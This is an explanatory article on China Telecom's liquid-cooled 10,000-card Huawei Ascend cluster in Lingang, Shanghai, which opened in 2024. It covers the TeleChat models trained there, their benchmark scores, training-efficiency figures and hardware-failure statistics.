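# China Telecom's 10,000-Card Domestic-Chip AI Cluster in Lingang, Shanghai

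## What the Lingang cluster is and what China Telecom announced

The Lingang pool is an AI computing cluster in the Lingang New Area, a free-trade zone on the south-eastern edge of Shanghai. Tianyi Cloud, the cloud company of the state-owned operator China Telecom, opened it on 22 March 2024. The company describes it as a single liquid-cooled system of 10,000 AI accelerators, all of them domestic chips. Chinese officials and companies call a chip "domestic" if a Chinese firm designed it, even if the factory or the memory is foreign.

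The cluster attracted attention because most large language models had been trained on Nvidia chips, and the United States had barred Chinese buyers from getting the best of them. A working cluster of this size would suggest that Chinese-designed chips could replace Nvidia's in large training runs. China Telecom has since built more, and by December 2026 it had six domestic clusters in the 10,000-card class, according to IT之家 (IT Home), in *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026).

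Three parts of China Telecom were involved in the project. Tianyi Cloud built the pool and runs it. The Shanghai branch, Shanghai Telecom, presented it to the city's AI firms. Lingang Computing Power builds and operates the information park where the pool stands. China Telecom set up that company in 2021, according to *为临港注入数字化发展新动力* (Fu [付], 2024), a newspaper feature that quotes only people from China Telecom.

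### Cards, clusters and export controls

Chinese operators measure their AI centres by the number of accelerator cards, which are processors with their own memory, designed to do many multiplications and additions at once. Training a language model consists almost entirely of this arithmetic. The system predicts the next token (a piece of text), compares the prediction with the real text, and slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, needs far less computing per token.

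By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. If each card sustains 100 trillion operations a second, one server with eight cards would need about 240 years, and 10,000 cards would need about 70 days.

Memory is a second limit. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, because the system stores each parameter along with its pending adjustment and some running averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the memory of 250 cards with 64 gigabytes each, before it processes any text.

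Cards that share a model in this way must exchange results at every step, many thousands of times in a run. One slow link or failed card can hold up all the others, so the network between the cards matters about as much as the cards themselves. This network distinguishes a cluster from a warehouse of servers. Jiemian's *Inside Shanghai's "10,000-GPU clusters"*, a report on another site in the city, describes such systems as linking graphics processors "into a unified engine".

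Much AI work does not need a cluster this large. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), a government research institute, assigns the initial training of large general models to 10,000-card clusters of high-end chips. It considers small and medium-sized centres sufficient for inference and for training or adjusting models of around ten billion parameters or fewer.

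American rules had made such clusters hard to build with foreign chips. The first controls, of 7 October 2022, were based partly on the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia designed versions for China with links slow enough to be allowed. On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and restricted any chip above either a performance threshold or a new threshold for performance per unit of chip area, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022). The government then told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately, instead of after the usual 30 days, to its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

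Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged that the department would probably refuse a licence to export an H100 to China. It expected Chinese companies to rely on their stockpiles for a while and to look harder for domestic chips. China Telecom's plans for Lingang already leaned towards domestic chips. When the company first proposed a computing centre there, the South China Morning Post reported that the centre would mainly serve the local development of graphics processors, and connected this with the limits on Nvidia's sales.

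### From launch event to opening, January to March 2024

The public record of the cluster begins on 22 January 2024, when Shanghai Telecom and the inner-city district of Xuhui held a launch event for a public AI computing service. A deputy general manager of Tianyi Cloud attended. The next day, the city's industry regulator, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, published a notice titled *China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction* (2024). Only the headline mentions the start of construction. The body lists the guests and summarises an official's speech, without mentioning Lingang or the number of cards.

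Xuhui's part in the event makes sense because the cluster's potential customers are there. The district hosts Model Speed Space (模速空间), a group of offices for companies that develop large models and need computing hardware they cannot house. Wenhui Daily (文汇报, 2024) reported in October that Shanghai Telecom sells them a fibre connection that reaches the Lingang centre in one millisecond. The figure is plausible, since Lingang is about 60 kilometres away and light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond. Companies can use the link to send data and start jobs from their own offices, while the heavy traffic between cards stays inside the cluster.

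China Telecom announced the opening on 22 March, two months after the event. Tianyi Cloud (天翼云, 2024) published the fullest account the following day. It said that it had started building a public AI computing centre of 15,000 cards in the Lingang park early that year, and called the centre the largest of any telecom operator in the country. It also said that the park's first domestic 10,000-card pool was now in commercial operation and that eight partners had declared they would move in as its first users. Tianyi Cloud did not name the partners. Their declarations are weaker evidence of demand than contracts or records of use.

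Sixty days is very little time to build a data centre of this size, so "construction" in January most likely meant that Tianyi Cloud was installing and connecting machines in an existing building. *China's Computing Power Industry Accelerates Global Collaboration* (2025), a weak source published on an equipment vendor's website, dates the park's first phase to 2022. In April 2024 Tianyi Cloud (2024) reported a trade-association award for the Shanghai node of its "2023" AI computing pool, and the year in that title suggests that the company had planned the project before the January event.

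Tianyi Cloud's opening announcement omitted the cluster's total computing power, price and exact number of cards. Tianyi Cloud also named no chip maker, although other documents point to Huawei. It said only that its management software supports several domestic chips, not which ones the cluster uses.

### Layout, cooling and software

Tianyi Cloud calls the layout a "magic cube" (魔方, the Chinese name for Rubik's cube), with the network in the middle and the computing equipment arranged in layers around it. The company did not explain the choice, but the reason is probably cable length. Placing the switches in the centre of the hall rather than at the edge makes the cables shorter and more nearly equal in length, which saves money on optical parts and keeps delays even. The company says the layout links all 10,000 cards at high speed with "lossless" communication, meaning that the network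 avoids dropping data packets under load. Dropped packets have to be sent again, which delays every card that needs them. The announcement gives no figures for bandwidth per card or for delay, so outsiders cannot compare the design with other clusters.

Tianyi Cloud also wrote that the pool meets the needs of training models with a trillion parameters. The pool has enough memory, since by the calculation above 250 cards could hold such a model and the pool has forty times as many. But at the rate assumed earlier, 10,000 cards would need almost two years to train a trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token. Many developers avoid such long training times with designs that use only a fraction of the parameters for each token.

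The cluster uses liquid cooling because its closely packed accelerators give off more heat than moving air can easily carry away. Liquid carries much more heat than the same volume of air. Tianyi Cloud houses its custom liquid-cooled servers in what it calls liquid-cooled DC cabins, modules that also contain the power and cooling equipment of a data centre.

The usual measure for such a system is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre draws divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A perfect score is 1. In its April notice, Tianyi Cloud claimed a PUE "as low as 1.12" for its data-centre design. At that value, a centre whose computers draw 10 megawatts needs another 1.2 megawatts for cooling, power conversion and other uses. The company said in the notice that the Lingang pool uses these cabins, but it published no measurement from Lingang.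 "As low as" also suggests a best case. PUE changes with the weather and with how busy the machines are, and the full-year average in Shanghai, with its humid summers and mild winters, could well be higher.

Three software platforms sit on top of the hardware, all of them running on TeleCloudOS 4.0, the company's own cloud operating system.

- **Yunxiao (云骁)** manages the cluster itself. It brings computing, storage and network under one control system, watches for faults and speeds up data transfer. In a company feature of June 2024, Tianyi Cloud (2024) added that Yunxiao uses RoCE, a method for moving data directly between the memories of different machines over Ethernet, and that it can predict faults as well as detect them.
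- **Huiju (慧聚)** is the set of tools that a model developer works with, covering training, fine-tuning and inference. Among its functions is resuming an interrupted run from a saved copy, which spares the customer from starting again after a breakdown.
- **Xirang (息壤)** works across sites. Tianyi Cloud (2024), in a notice for a Shanghai trade fair that June, described it as scheduling and trading computing power from different regions and different providers. In Shanghai it also takes in scattered capacity that other companies own.

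Xirang matters least when the 10,000 cards are used as a training machine. Linking separate centres helps a provider find a free machine for a customer's job, but it does not turn them into one cluster, because connections between sites are far slower than those inside a hall. Xirang still matters to the business because Tianyi Cloud offers the pool as a public service, and many of its customers will want a small share of it for a short time.

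### The claim to be first

Tianyi Cloud called the pool China's first domestic, single-pool, liquid-cooled cluster of 10,000 cards in formal operation, and each of those qualifiers excludes some possible rivals.

| Qualifier | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Domestic (国产) | Clusters of Nvidia or other foreign-designed cards, whatever their size |
| Single pool (单池) | Operators with 10,000 domestic cards spread over several sites or several separate clusters |
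| 10,000 cards (万卡) | Smaller domestic clusters, however early |
| Liquid-cooled (液冷) | Air-cooled domestic clusters of the same size or larger |
| In formal operation (投入正式运营) | Clusters that a rival had announced, or was still building or testing |

The claim is therefore compatible with an earlier air-cooled cluster of 10,000 domestic cards, and with a larger cluster of foreign cards. Its only support is the company's own statement. The city repeated a version of it in a January notice, but at a joint event with the company, two months before the cluster opened. The notice's headline also omitted "single pool" and any reference to operation.

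The wording kept changing. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, the chairman of Tianyi Cloud (2024) presented the Lingang pool and a newer sister pool in Beijing as the first two of their type to be finished and "truly" in production. He also added the word "public", which excludes clusters that companies build for their own use. The word "truly" seems to be a dig at competitors whose announced clusters were not yet running.

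Other Chinese systems have also been called "firsts", so the qualifiers in each claim matter. A Shenzhen cluster that started up in March 2026 also has 10,000 cards, and its project materials present it as the first of its capacity with fully domestic chips, servers, network, storage and software, DIGITIMES Asia reported. China Telecom itself has claimed the country's first supercomputer made entirely from Chinese components for a site in Wuhan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's first natively built supercomputer goes online*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Lingang announcement, in which Tianyi Cloud also called the Shanghai centre "fully domestic". Either the company counts supercomputers and AI clusters separately, or "fully domestic" covered less in Lingang than in Wuhan. It is safest to read the Lingang claim with all its qualifiers and to take "domestic" as referring to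 the design of the accelerators.

### 10,000 cards opened, 15,000 planned

The 15,000 cards in the March announcement refer to the centre that Tianyi Cloud had begun to build, while the 10,000 refer to the pool it opened. The company did not explain how the two relate. Presumably the pool was the first part of the centre, with 5,000 cards still to come, either as an extension or as separate capacity for smaller jobs.

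No public confirmation of the full 15,000 has surfaced. In August 2024 Fu put the cluster at more than 10,000 cards. Tianyi Cloud (2024) still called it a 10,000-card pool that September, and the vendor's February 2025 article has the same number. The rest may still have arrived, because the Chinese term *wanka* (万卡), "ten thousand cards", can mean a size class as well as a count, and a pool of 15,000 would still belong to that class. The 10,000 is therefore best read as a round number.

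Much larger published figures are for the park around the pool. Fu says 100,000 cards are planned for the park's first phase alone, divided among clusters for training, inference and graphics rendering. Work on a 25-billion-yuan second phase began in December 2025, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *China Telecom launches Phase II of its Lin-gang data center* (2025).

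## Which chips it uses and which models were trained on it

The Lingang pool almost certainly runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B, an accelerator that Huawei calls a neural processing unit (NPU). Tianyi Cloud did not name the chip when it opened the pool. The evidence comes mostly from papers by China Telecom's Institute of Artificial Intelligence (TeleAI), which develops the TeleChat language models and trained the larger ones at Tianyi Cloud's Shanghai centre.

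### Evidence for the Ascend 910B

Engineers adapted a version of the first TeleChat to Huawei's Ascend processors, an early sign of Huawei's involvement. The change notes to Ascend's *telechat模型-训练指导* ("TeleChat model: training guide") label it a "customer model" (客户模型). But in July 2024, four months after the pool opened, *China Telecom's practice of AI in the network*, by Zhang, listed Nvidia, Sugon, Huawei Ascend, Kunlunxin and "Cambrian" (presumably the Chinese chip designer Cambricon) in the company's computing layer. On that evidence, any of the four Chinese suppliers could have equipped Lingang.

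In September 2024, TeleAI announced that it had trained two large models entirely on domestic chips, the 115-billion-parameter TeleChat2-115B and an unnamed model with one trillion parameters. According to Jiang's South China Morning Post article, *China Telecom say AI model with 1 trillion parameters trained with Chinese chips*, TeleAI did not name the supplier, but China Telecom had a partnership with Huawei. Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* reported that the company had previously said it was using Ascend processors. In *One of the world's largest mobile networks…*, Williams also thought Huawei was the likely supplier, but cited a report that China Telecom was exploring Cambricon's hardware too. All three articles drew on the same announcement, so they are not independent confirmations.

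The software for TeleChat2 also suggests that Huawei chips were used. The code-hosting site GitCode offers a version of the model for MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework for training AI models and an alternative to the more common PyTorch. The developers measured the model's speed on the Atlas 800T A2, a Huawei server with eight NPUs. Fine-tuning the 35-billion-parameter version ran at 516 tokens per second per card. These tests covered fine-tuning and inference, which need only a few servers, so they are only indirect evidence of which chips were used for pretraining, the much larger job of initial training on trillions of tokens.

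In July 2025, TeleAI reported in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) that it had trained these models on an Atlas 900 A2 cluster with up to 8,000 Ascend NPUs at "ctyun's Shanghai compute center". CTyun is Tianyi Cloud's brand name, and the Atlas 900 A2 is Huawei's cluster product of the same generation as the 800T A2 server. The cluster's network uses RoCE, the same Ethernet method as Tianyi Cloud's Yunxiao platform, and TeleAI thanked two Huawei teams for engineering support. This report is the best single piece of evidence because the people who ran the training identified the supplier, the operator and the city, although they did not give the chip's model number.

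The chip's model number emerged with the next generation of models, TeleChat3. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025), written by TeleAI and Huawei staff, cited a Huawei document on the Ascend 910B and the Atlas 900 as the reference for the cluster. In January 2026, KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips* and RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* both explicitly named the 910B, and RCR Wireless said the training took place in Lingang.

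Huawei's release schedule rules out its next accelerator, the Ascend 910C, which packages two dies together. Williams and Silicon UK both noted that Huawei was only beginning to send samples to potential customers in September 2024, six months after the pool opened.

### The site and the remaining cards

Wang and colleagues did not mention Lingang, but their "Shanghai compute center" is very likely the Lingang pool. In September 2024 Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) listed only one completed pool of this size in Shanghai, and a job on 6,000 to 8,000 cards would not fit in a much smaller cluster. The location in RCR Wireless's article is consistent with this, although the article gives no source for it and is about the later TeleChat3 models.

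The dates are also consistent with TeleChat2-115B having been trained on the pool, since the model was announced roughly six months after the pool opened. At six operations per parameter per token, training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6.9 × 10^24 operations. That would take about 130 days on 6,144 cards, the largest configuration for which Wang and colleagues published results, if each card sustained 100 trillion operations a second.

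The TeleChat papers account for about 8,000 of the pool's 10,000 cards. The other 2,000 or so are probably Ascend chips too, since Tianyi Cloud describes the pool as a single cluster. Accelerators from different makers are hard to use together in one training job because they differ in speed, software and the links between them. But Tianyi Cloud's management software supports several domestic chips, and China Telecom had other suppliers, so a minority of the cards may come from Cambricon or another maker, especially among the 5,000 that Tianyi Cloud planned to add.

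### "Tens of thousands" of chips

Jiang wrote that TeleAI had used "tens of thousands" of domestic chips, and the English-language reports that followed gave the same figure. Wang and colleagues later gave a figure of up to 8,000.

The most likely explanation is a loose translation of *wanka*, a term for the "ten-thousand-card" size class that a translator could easily render as "tens of thousands". Tianyi Cloud used the term for its Shanghai and Beijing pools in the same month as TeleAI's announcement, and a job on 8,000 cards in such a pool could be described as *wanka* training.

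TeleAI may also have trained its two models in different cities and added the pools together, which would give about 20,000 cards. Limited chip supply makes a much higher number unlikely. ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend chips in 2024 but had received fewer than 30,000 by July, according to a Reuters report relayed by Silicon UK. For TeleChat2, 8,000 cards is the better figure because it comes from the engineers' own description of the cluster.

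### The TeleChat models

Wang and colleagues reported that TeleAI trained the first TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100s. TeleAI moved to the Shanghai centre when it scaled up, switching to domestic chips and to more than ten times as many cards.

The models from Shanghai are either dense or mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active.

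| Model | Parameters | Type | Pretraining tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 | 35 billion and 115 billion | Dense | 10 trillion | Released |
| TeleChat3-36B | 36 billion | Dense | — | Released |
| TeleChat3-105B | 105 billion, 4.7 billion active | Mixture of experts | 15 trillion | Released |
| TeleChat3-438B | 438 billion | Mixture of experts | — | Not in the January 2026 release |
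| TeleChat3-1119B | 1,119 billion | Mixture of experts | — | Not in the January 2026 release |

TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 share one architecture and differ mainly in their later training. TeleAI pretrained TeleChat2 on passages of up to about 8,000 tokens, then extended this to 128,000 for the larger model and 256,000 for the smaller. It then fine-tuned TeleChat2 on sample answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. For TeleChat2.5 and T1, it added pretraining on specialised subjects, followed by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model tries problems in mathematics and programming and receives a reward for correct solutions. T1 reasons at length before it answers, while TeleChat2.5 answers quickly.

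Newer models do not necessarily need more computing power. MindSpore (2026) reported that TeleChat3-105B has 192 experts, and that each token uses four of them plus one expert shared by all tokens. Because only 4.7 billion parameters are active, its pretraining took about 4.2 × 10^23 operations by the same rule, a sixteenth of what TeleChat2-115B needed. At the rate assumed above, 1,000 cards could do this in about seven weeks. Liu and colleagues also wrote that they had trained it on "modest clusters". TeleChat2-115B, the older, dense model, therefore better demonstrates training on thousands of Ascend chips, although TeleChat3-105B drew more attention as a domestic achievement.

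TeleAI released the weights (parameter values) of the finished 35-billion- and 115-billion-parameter models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and test them. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no base model (the version before fine-tuning), no documentation of the training data and no clear licence for TeleChat2.5. Without the base model and data documentation, outsiders cannot retrace its pretraining. The release also does not confirm which chips were used, because weights contain no record of the hardware that produced them.

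### The trillion-parameter models

Little is known about the trillion-parameter model from September 2024 beyond its size and TeleAI's statement that it used only domestic chips. Liu and colleagues trained a later model, TeleChat3-1119B, on 8,192 NPUs. It has 61 layers with 384 experts each, and in each layer every token uses eight of those experts and one shared expert. It is unclear whether TeleChat3-1119B was developed from the 2024 model.

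Based on the dimensions that Liu and colleagues published, the experts that process any one token contain about 26 billion parameters in total. Even counting the rest of the network, the trillion-parameter model needs well under half as much arithmetic per token as the dense TeleChat2-115B. This let TeleAI train a model of this size without occupying the whole pool for years. The difficulty is in memory and communication, because the model must be spread over many cards, and in each layer the system must send tokens to the right experts and then return the results.

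Liu and colleagues did not report how many tokens the largest model had processed, how long training took or how well the model performed. They referred to "successful end-to-end training practices", which could mean a complete training run or a shorter one that went through every step. The paper is good evidence that the software worked on 8,192 NPUs, but weaker evidence that TeleAI finished a competitive trillion-parameter model.

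### How good the models are

Wang and colleagues report that, in TeleAI's own tests, T1-115B scored 94.0 per cent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 90.0 for o1-mini and 75.0 for GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024. The comparison with GPT-4o favours T1 because GPT-4o does not reason at length before answering. TeleChat2.5-115B, which also answers without lengthy reasoning, scored 87.0. T1 and GPT-4o scored almost the same on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, at 80.15 and 80.18.

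T1 scored below the best Chinese competitor on the same tests. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released six months before the paper, scored 97.2 on MATH500 and 83.7 on IFEval. Among smaller models, T1-35B scored 90.0 on MATH500, compared with 93.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

It is harder to say how TeleChat3 compared with other models at its release. MindSpore claimed that the 105-billion-parameter model matched the industry's leaders in question answering, writing, mathematics, programming and agentic tasks. KrASIA wrote that the TeleChat3 models still lagged behind leading US models on key benchmarks, but gave no scores. RCR Wireless found no direct comparison with GPT-5 or Claude and advised scepticism until outsiders had tested the company's claims. KrASIA's assessment is more plausible. A model with 4.7 billion active parameters can be good for its running cost, but it would be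 surprising if it matched the largest commercial systems.

These scores are weak evidence of how good the cluster is, because a model's quality depends heavily on its data, design and later training. For example, the 115-billion-parameter versions of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1 share an architecture and initial pretraining, but scored 72.0, 87.0 and 94.0 on MATH500. TeleAI could have got much the same results with Nvidia chips, and a slow or unreliable cluster can also produce a good model if the developer is willing to wait.

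The base model's results reflect pretraining more directly than those of the fine-tuned model, and they were mixed. Wang and colleagues compared the 115-billion-parameter version with Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-72B. The 115-billion-parameter model scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (81.0 against 77.2), but lower on the harder MMLU-Pro (53.2 against 63.8). These results may be due more to the training data than to the chips.

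A working model does show that the chips and software calculated accurately enough for training to succeed, which developers cannot take for granted when they change hardware. Before one run on thousands of devices, Liu and colleagues found that training went differently on two hardware platforms. They traced the problem to the software frameworks, which inconsistently applied weight decay, a routine step that keeps parameters from growing too large. Comparing chip specifications would not have revealed this fault. After the team fixed it, the results matched.

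### Other users of the pool

TeleAI is the best-documented user of the Lingang pool, and its training runs would have limited what the eight unnamed partners from the opening announcement could do there. A run on 6,144 of the 10,000 cards leaves nearly 4,000 for everyone else, and a run on 8,192 leaves fewer than 2,000. While TeleAI was training its largest models, other customers could have fine-tuned models or run finished ones, but anyone who needed most of the cluster would have had to wait.

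## Measured training speed and hardware failures

Wang and colleagues published figures on training speed and hardware failures from the pretraining of TeleChat2 at Tianyi Cloud's Shanghai centre. On 6,144 cards, TeleAI reached about a third of the chips' theoretical computing speed. That is workable for a cluster of this size, though Huawei has reported a much higher share for a similar model on similar hardware.

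### What utilization measures

Engineers usually express training speed as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's necessary calculations. For a dense model the formula is roughly:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (cards × peak operations per second per card)

MFU is the arithmetic that the model needs, at six operations per parameter per token, divided by the arithmetic that the cards could do if they never waited. It falls when a card waits for data from memory or from another card, and when the system repeats work. To save memory, TeleAI discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later. This recalculation keeps a chip busy but is not included in the arithmetic the model needs.

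MFU differs from uptime, the share of time the cluster is available. A cluster can run all week without a fault and still have an MFU of 34 per cent. Developers also differ on whether to include the slow periods around breakdowns in their average MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained with Nvidia B300 chips, gives an MFU of 21 per cent in steady running and 18 per cent when the slow start after each restart is included.

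Neither measure shows how much of a cluster customers have rented, because customers can leave rented cards idle and operators can run their own jobs on unrented ones. The TeleChat papers give no rental figure for the pool, so they are evidence of its technical performance but not of its commercial success.

### The network and the division of work

Huawei's own short-range links connect the eight NPUs in each server, and traffic between servers travels over 200-gigabit Ethernet. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether each NPU has its own 200-gigabit link or the eight share one, but they describe the connection as running between "processing units", which suggests one each. A 200-gigabit link carries 25 gigabytes a second. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 392 gigabytes a second for the links inside a server, so communication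 is much faster within a server than between servers.

The switches form a two-layer Clos network. Servers connect to a lower layer of switches, and each of those connects to an upper layer that carries traffic between them. In TeleAI's network, the lower switches have as much capacity to the upper layer as to the servers, so in principle every server can send at full speed at once. But two large transfers can still end up on the same cable while another is idle, so the network also has a load-balancing system that spreads the traffic.

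TeleAI divided TeleChat2-115B among the cards to suit this layout. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer among the eight cards in a server. Those cards must combine partial results repeatedly within every layer, so they need the fastest links. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of cards, called stages. There are eight stages, so each holds about twelve of the model's 96 layers and passes its output to the next. Eight stages of eight cards make 64 cards, which together hold one copy of the model.

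Data parallelism then runs many copies of the model side by side on different text and combines their adjustments after each step. A job on 512 cards runs eight copies, and a job on 6,144 cards runs 96. For passages of 128,000 tokens, TeleAI also used context parallelism, which splits each passage among several groups of cards.

| Cards | Sequence length (tokens) | Copies of the model | Pipeline stages | Layer groups per card | Sequences per copy per step | Idle time ÷ working time | MFU |
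|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8k | 8 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 7/16 | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8k | 64 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7/16 | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8k | 96 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7/24 | 34.1% |
| 4,096 | 128k | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3/8 | 34.5% |

Wang and colleagues measured the MFU. The idle-time column is calculated from their settings, on the assumption that the system feeds one sequence at a time into the pipeline.

MFU fell by only 2.2 percentage points between 512 and 6,144 cards, so twelve times as many cards trained the model about 11.3 times as fast. This good scaling suggests that the network did not become a severe bottleneck at 6,144 cards.

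### How much the pipeline explains

A pipeline wastes time at the beginning and end of each step. The last stage sits idle until the first piece of text has passed through the seven stages before it, and a similar wait occurs as the pipeline empties. To reduce this idle time, the system splits each step's text into small pieces, called micro-batches, and feeds them in one after another. With p stages and m micro-batches, each card works for m units of time and waits for p − 1.

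Engineers can shorten the wait by giving each card several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model. A micro-batch then passes through the pipeline several times, and each card receives its first work sooner. With v groups per card, the ratio of idle time to working time is:

(p − 1) ÷ (v × m)

On 512 cards, each copy of the model handled 16 sequences per step, so the ratio of idle to working time was 7/16 and cards were idle for 30 per cent of the total time. On 4,096 cards, each copy handled only eight sequences. TeleAI could not add more because a model can learn less well if it processes too much text between adjustments, and the team kept each step to between 4 and 8 million tokens early in training. With one group of layers per card, the ratio would have doubled to 7/8, but two groups kept it at 7/16. On 6,144 cards, three groups reduced the ratio to 7/24, which made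 idle time 23 per cent of the total.

The calculation explains how TeleAI avoided a large loss of efficiency as the cluster grew. It does not explain why MFU fell by 2.5 points between 512 and 4,096 cards, since the ratio is the same at both sizes. The most likely cause is slower communication, because 64 copies have to combine their adjustments instead of eight, and splitting the layers into more groups means more transfers between stages.

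The increase to 6,144 cards suggests the same thing. If only the idle time had changed, MFU would have risen from 33.8 to about 37.6 per cent, but it rose only to 34.1. Other overheads apparently offset most of the gain, although the formula is also simplified. It assumes that all stages take equally long, whereas TeleAI gave fewer layers to some stages because they were short of memory.

The 34.5 per cent for long sequences may not be equivalent to the figures for short ones, because Wang and colleagues do not say how they counted operations. The six-operations rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention adds only about 6 per cent to the arithmetic of TeleChat2-115B at 8,000 tokens, but about 90 per cent at 128,000. Papers also differ in how they count it. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), on training with newer Ascend systems,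 counts only the pairs of tokens that the model has to relate, about half of all possible pairs.

### How long TeleChat2-115B took to train

TeleAI did not publish how long the main training run took, but the measured MFU can refine the earlier estimate. Pretraining needed about 6.9 × 10^24 operations. The job most likely used 6,144 cards, because Wang and colleagues list 6 million tokens per step among the model's training settings, and only the 6,144-card configuration matches that.

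Sources disagree on the other input, the peak speed of an Ascend 910B. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 294.9 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Li and colleagues use 376 trillion, give or take 6 per cent, and cite a second-hand estimate of about 400 trillion, attributed to CSET. They write that Huawei has never published specifications for the chip itself.

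The sources probably disagree partly because "910B" covers several versions. Xue and colleagues' table describes a chip with 20 AI cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend chips, lists 24 for a version called the 910B2. At the same speed per core, 24 cores would reach about 354 trillion operations per second, which is within Li and colleagues' range but well below 400. No source identifies which version the Shanghai cluster uses.

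If each card had a peak speed of 295 trillion operations per second, then at 34.1 per cent MFU it sustained about 100 trillion, the rate assumed earlier. The 6,144 cards together would have processed about 900,000 tokens per second, with each step taking about seven seconds and the whole run about 129 days. If the peak was 400 trillion, the run would have taken about 95 days.

Both estimates fit into the roughly six months between the pool's opening and TeleAI's announcement of the model. With the lower peak, however, the schedule is tighter than it seems, because pretraining the 35-billion-parameter version on the same cards would have added about 39 days and the team also needed time for fine-tuning. TeleAI also announced a trillion-parameter model at the same time. The team could have trained the smaller model on other cards in parallel, or started before the pool formally opened. A run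 on 4,096 cards would have taken about 196 days with the lower peak and 144 with the higher one.

The estimate does not show when the run took place, because Wang and colleagues give no start or end date. It is also based on the assumption that the MFU in their table is the average for the whole run.

### Hardware failures

Hardware faults were the main cause of interruptions during TeleChat2's pretraining. Wang and colleagues list 184 of them by type:

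| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Optical modules | 36 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 33 |
| Other memory | 14 |
| Data processing units (DPUs) | 14 |
| AI cores | 6 |
| Optical cables | 5 |
| Motherboards | 5 |
| Other named types | 14 |
| Unspecified | 57 |

Optical modules convert electrical signals into light for the cables between machines, and HBM is the stack of fast memory packaged with the accelerator. Together they account for 69 failures, more than a third of the total. Only eight failures were of AI cores or whole NPUs. The parts around the processor, especially its memory and network connections, evidently failed more often than the processor itself, although the 57 unspecified failures could change the size of the gap.

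TeleAI responded by inspecting memory and optical modules more often, tightening its rules for replacing parts and adopting a faster way to save and reload a run. Wang and colleagues report that the core hardware then ran for an average of four days between failures and 21 days at most. Weekly uptime stayed above 99 per cent, and the longest unbroken training session lasted 288 hours, or 12 days. That is shorter than the longest gap between hardware failures, so other things, such as software faults or planned changes, must also have stopped training.

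These figures cannot all describe the same events over the same period. At one failure every four days, 184 failures would take two years, but Wang and colleagues published their report only 16 months after the pool opened. If all 184 happened during a 129-day run, there was one about every 17 hours.

The four-day average probably covers only failures of core equipment late in pretraining, while the longer list includes early failures and parts that technicians replaced without stopping the job. The uptime figure supports this reading. One per cent of a week is about 100 minutes, so a cluster that stopped ten times a week would have had to recover within about ten minutes each time. If it stopped every four days, it would have had almost an hour for each recovery. Alternatively, TeleAI may have counted uptime as the share of machines available rather than the share of time spent training.

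The team also reported that the weekly failure rate stayed below 1 per cent in the middle and later stages, but did not say what the percentage was of. If it was of servers, up to seven of the 768 in a 6,144-card job could have failed each week, which is closer to the long list than to the four-day average.

TeleAI still lacked efficient tools for diagnosing faults, and its engineers had trouble interpreting error codes and finding the machine where a fault had begun. This is a serious handicap in a large cluster, where a single failed card may cause many machines to report errors at once. The engineers also could not properly monitor how full or how fast the shared storage was. Wang and colleagues wrote that these gaps prolonged downtime, so the high uptime figure may have depended on a lot of manual work.

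### Tuning for TeleChat3

The TeleChat3 models had different problems because they are mixture-of-experts models, in which moving tokens to and from the experts produces many short calculations and a lot of data traffic. Liu and colleagues describe several changes that made this faster.

The largest gain came from adjusting a power-saving feature. An Ascend NPU lowers its clock speed when its calculations become very short, a feature meant for light workloads. The short calculations involved in sending tokens to experts triggered this mode during training. Changing the threshold in the chips' firmware raised throughput by 25 to 30 per cent on 4,096 devices.

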